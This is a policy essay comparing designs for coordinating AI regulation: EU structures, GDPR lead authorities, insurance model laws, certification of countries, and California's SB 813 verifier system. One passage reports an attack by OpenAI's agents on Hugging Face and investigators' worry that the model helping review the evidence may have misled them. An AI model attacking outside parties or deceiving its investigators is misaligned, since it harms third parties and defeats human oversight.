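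The main objection is that anyone who captures the frontier authority controls the rules for the most important models. The EU partly addresses this with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which it set up in June 2026. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that no country can have more than three members. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that lets the Commission use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. So the panel can make it harder for the AI Office to ignore a problem, but it can't fine anyone or withdraw a model. A national floor in the United States would protect better against capture, because states could keep enforcing their own stricter frontier laws.

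### A lead authority for each company

Under mutual recognition, a decision by one authority counts in the others' territory too. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, combines this with a lead authority. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main European office takes the lead:

1. People can complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the case on to the lead authority.
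2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. They have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a vote, settles the dispute. The lead authority has to follow its ruling.

Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their main European offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the cases against them that affect people across the EU. Critics think it has been too slow and too lenient, and point out that the Irish economy depends heavily on these companies. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, but the regulator disputed the figure.

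The board has made some Irish decisions much tougher. In a 2021 case against WhatsApp, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the fine after the board's ruling was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The board required one, which came to €1.2 billion.

By early 2025 Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion of the roughly €5.9 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, according to the law firm DLA Piper. But almost €1.4 billion of the Irish total came from the board's intervention in the WhatsApp and Meta cases. Companies had also appealed against the largest fines, so Ireland had collected only a small part of the money.

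Helen Dixon, who ran the Irish regulator until 2024, told critics that investigations take time because the decisions have to survive in court. That is fair for very large fines, but it doesn't explain why Ireland wanted smaller ones. The EU has since passed a law that applies from April 2027 and sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months.

A lead authority reduces the others' independence. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no main office in the EU. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users, so Ireland's authority is now the lead. Italy can still impose temporary measures in an emergency, but otherwise it has to object to Ireland's draft decisions and rely on the European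 Data Protection Board to agree.

Small companies benefit because a company that expands from Portugal to ten other EU countries still deals mainly with the Portuguese authority and can reuse nearly all of its compliance work.

Copying this system for frontier AI worldwide would be risky. If the lead authority were in the country where a developer has its headquarters, the United States would lead on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it has the most to lose economically from restricting them. In the European system, a board can overrule a lenient lead authority by binding vote. No comparable board exists outside the EU, and the United States would be unlikely to accept one.

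### Model laws that states adopt one by one

States can also coordinate by adopting the same text, without giving anyone authority over them. American insurance regulators have worked this way for more than a century. Congress left most insurance regulation to the states in 1945, and the states' chief regulators write model laws together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

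In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It asks insurers to write down how they govern their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the companies that supply their data and models. It also lists the documents a regulator may ask to see.

By late 2025 about two dozen jurisdictions, counting the District of Columbia, had adopted the bulletin. A few other states, including New York and Colorado, had written their own rules. The bulletin reached about half the country in two years, which is quick for a model text, largely because a commissioner can issue a bulletin without asking the legislature. For the same reason, a bulletin can't create new legal duties and only explains how existing insurance law applies to AI.

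Insurers in states that haven't adopted the model bulletin still have to obey existing state laws against unfair insurance practices, on which the bulletin is based. This partly answers the objection that the most permissive states will stay permissive because nothing happens to a state that ignores the model. Insurers also need permission to operate in each state where they sell, so a company can't avoid Connecticut's rules by moving to a state with weaker ones.

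This answer doesn't apply well to frontier models. States have regulated insurance for generations but have no similar body of older law on training dangerous AI. Also, a model trained in a lax state can harm people in other states.

The insurance regulators have a stronger method for rules on whether insurers can pay their claims. The association accredits a state's insurance department if the state has certain laws and enforces them properly. Other states rely on an accredited department's financial examinations. If a state lost its accreditation, insurers based there could face extra examinations by other states, so they have a reason to press their state to meet the standard. All fifty states are accredited. Accreditation doesn't require a state to adopt the AI bulletin, but the association could add AI rules to the requirements if its members agreed.

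Model laws cost small companies less to comply with than fifty different laws would, as long as states don't change the text much. Each state can still go further or refuse to adopt them. Companies such as Workday also draft model bills, so it matters who writes the text.

### Certifying countries

Accreditation could also work between countries. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions, and limiting trade with those that fail to qualify. The process would work like this:

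1. Governments set up an International AI Organization, which agrees minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. A country that wants a certificate writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and enforcement. If they meet the standards, it certifies the country. It doesn't certify companies or models, which remain the national regulator's job.
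4. Certified countries ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI went into making them.
5. Certified countries can also stop exports of AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both trade limits to earn its own certificate. Staying out would then cost more as more countries joined. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from lax AI rules and $200 million in profit on exports that the import ban would cover. If certified countries buy 20% of those exports, staying out loses the country $40 million, which is less than it earns from lax rules, so it keeps them. If they buy 80%, it loses $160 million and has a reason to join. The plan therefore needs several large markets among its first members.

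Aviation already has something similar. The United States checks whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails can't start new routes to the US. Most countries have accepted this because they want their airlines to fly there.

Aircraft are easy to see at an airport, but customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car part. Cloud companies could help somewhat. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, show that these companies can probably verify who their customers are, recognise a large training run and measure how much compute it uses. But without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company can't currently confirm which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

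Heim and colleagues, including Trager, also think this kind of oversight will succeed only if many countries adopt it. Certification would give countries a reason to adopt it, but certification also depends on many countries joining. Export controls on chips are the easiest part to start with, since the United States already requires licences for exports to many countries. But it decides whether to grant them based on its own interests, not on an agreed standard that any country could meet.

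A powerful country that refuses to take part is an even harder problem. If the United States or China failed to qualify, the certified countries would have to block a large part of their own trade or grant an exemption. The US won an exemption from the 15% minimum tax by threatening to retaliate, and it could do the same here. Trager and colleagues say certification could work as governments come to agree on the risks and on minimum standards. This is reasonable, but it means certification can't do much until governments agree.

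Certification would let countries keep their own regulators and set rules stricter than the minimum. It wouldn't cover military AI, so it would do little to stop a government from using AI against its own people. A careful small company could also lose its export markets because its government had failed certification.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private organisations to do much of the regulating. In their earliest version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company buys the services of one regulator. The regulators compete to offer cheaper or more convenient methods, but they may not compete by lowering safety, because the government checks that they all achieve its outcome.

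Private regulators could coordinate many jurisdictions without making their goals identical. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that these regulators adapt their services to different governments' requirements. A regulator with licences in ten countries could examine a model once and reuse most of the work, which would lower the cost for its customers. Hadfield and Clark don't expect the approach to work in all circumstances. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on their idea and predicts that competition between private bodies will help people discover how to use AI in governance.

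California has adopted part of the idea in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law creates a category of "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. California's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies. The law gave it until January 2028 to write the criteria, and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline to 1 May 2027.

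The final law is much weaker than a regulatory market. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it doesn't require any company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Judging by a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version might have protected certified developers from liability.

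Several of the law's provisions aim to prevent companies from capturing their verifiers:

- A verifier can accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result.
- It can't depend on that company for its operations or management.
- It has to report changes in its funding and governance to the agency and the legislature every year.
- The agency has to write procedures for suspending verifiers, which must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity.

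A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register before they can check compliance with California's AI laws from 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

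The legislature also changed who would set the standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June version that would have created a seven-member commission, with five chosen by the governor. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose some of the members, so that no branch of government had too much influence. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry. The final law replaced the commission with the agency and working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The working groups bring in more expertise, but an agency under the governor makes the decisions.

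### Who pays the verifiers

The rules against capture don't remove the most serious problem, which is that companies choose and pay their own verifiers. A company can't offer a bonus for a good result, but it can hire a different verifier next time. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

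METR's own work illustrates the difficulty. In the summer of 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TNW, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR relied on one of these models to read more than 70,000 messages and files, although a version of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. METR still published its findings, so depending on a company doesn't always silence an investigator, but a less well-known verifier might find it harder to risk publishing.

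A company that can choose among verifiers can also exploit their honest mistakes, just as it can when it needs permission from only one of several authorities. If it can try five verifiers and show only the best report, a 5% error rate again becomes a 23% chance of a wrong approval. If the state assigns one verifier and publishes the result, the chance stays at 5%. The real error rate may be higher, because tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes this difficulty.

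Hadfield helped write a reply to this objection as one of four experts who advised California on strengthening its AI laws. In November 2026 they recommended licensing verifiers and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They also asked the state to consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) similarly proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Assignment would weaken the competition that regulatory markets depend on, but independence seems worth that loss when the harm could be catastrophic.

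The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) go well beyond verification. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law, but if the legislature adopts them, California's system will be closer to conventional regulation with private inspectors than to a market.

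Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI supported them. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring the agency to accept, where practical, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This could help a developer that has to pay for a yearly audit in Illinois anyway. Mondaq warns that acceptance won't be automatic, because someone has to check what the earlier report left out.

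SB 813 doesn't require small companies to pay anything. But if courts treat audits as a sign of care, companies that can afford them will be better protected from lawsuits. A $400,000 investigation would take 8% of a company's revenue if it earned $5 million a year. Ordinary audits should cost less than an inquiry into about 1,200 agents, though nobody knows the usual price yet. The expert group also wants a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would make audits more expensive but could give small developers cheaper access to computing power.

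### What has been tried

Authorities already use the first three designs, and the GDPR has by far the longest enforcement record. There appears to be no good evidence of how much the insurance bulletin has changed insurers' behaviour. For AI, certification of countries and a full regulatory market are still only proposals. California has passed its verifier law, but the agency hadn't published the criteria for verifiers by December 2026.

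| Design | Independent centres of power | Gap left by the most permissive jurisdiction | Cost to small companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by subject | Many for uses, one for frontier models | Closed inside the EU for models on its market; open outside | Low for frontier rules; varies for uses | In force in the EU; little enforcement yet |
| Lead authority | Partly; others can object but seldom act alone | Partly closed, if a board can overrule the lead | Low; mainly one authority to deal with | In use for EU data protection since 2018 |
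| Model laws | Yes; each state can refuse or amend | Open wherever states don't adopt the text | Fairly low if the texts stay similar | In use for insurance in about half the states |
| Certified countries | Yes, above a common minimum | Closed if large markets join and powerful countries comply | Uncertain; high for exporters in uncertified countries | On paper for AI |
| Licensed verifiers | Many verifiers, but one agency that approves them | Open while verification is voluntary | None required now; possibly high if audits become mandatory | California law passed; full market on paper |

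These designs can support one another. For example, several states could each license verifiers under a model law and agree to accept one another's reports. A start-up would then pay for one audit instead of several, and no single state could decide who may inspect AI companies. But a verifier that lost its licence in California might still get a licence from a lenient state, and every other state would have to accept its reports. The states would need a joint board that could overrule a bad approval, as the European board overruled Ireland.
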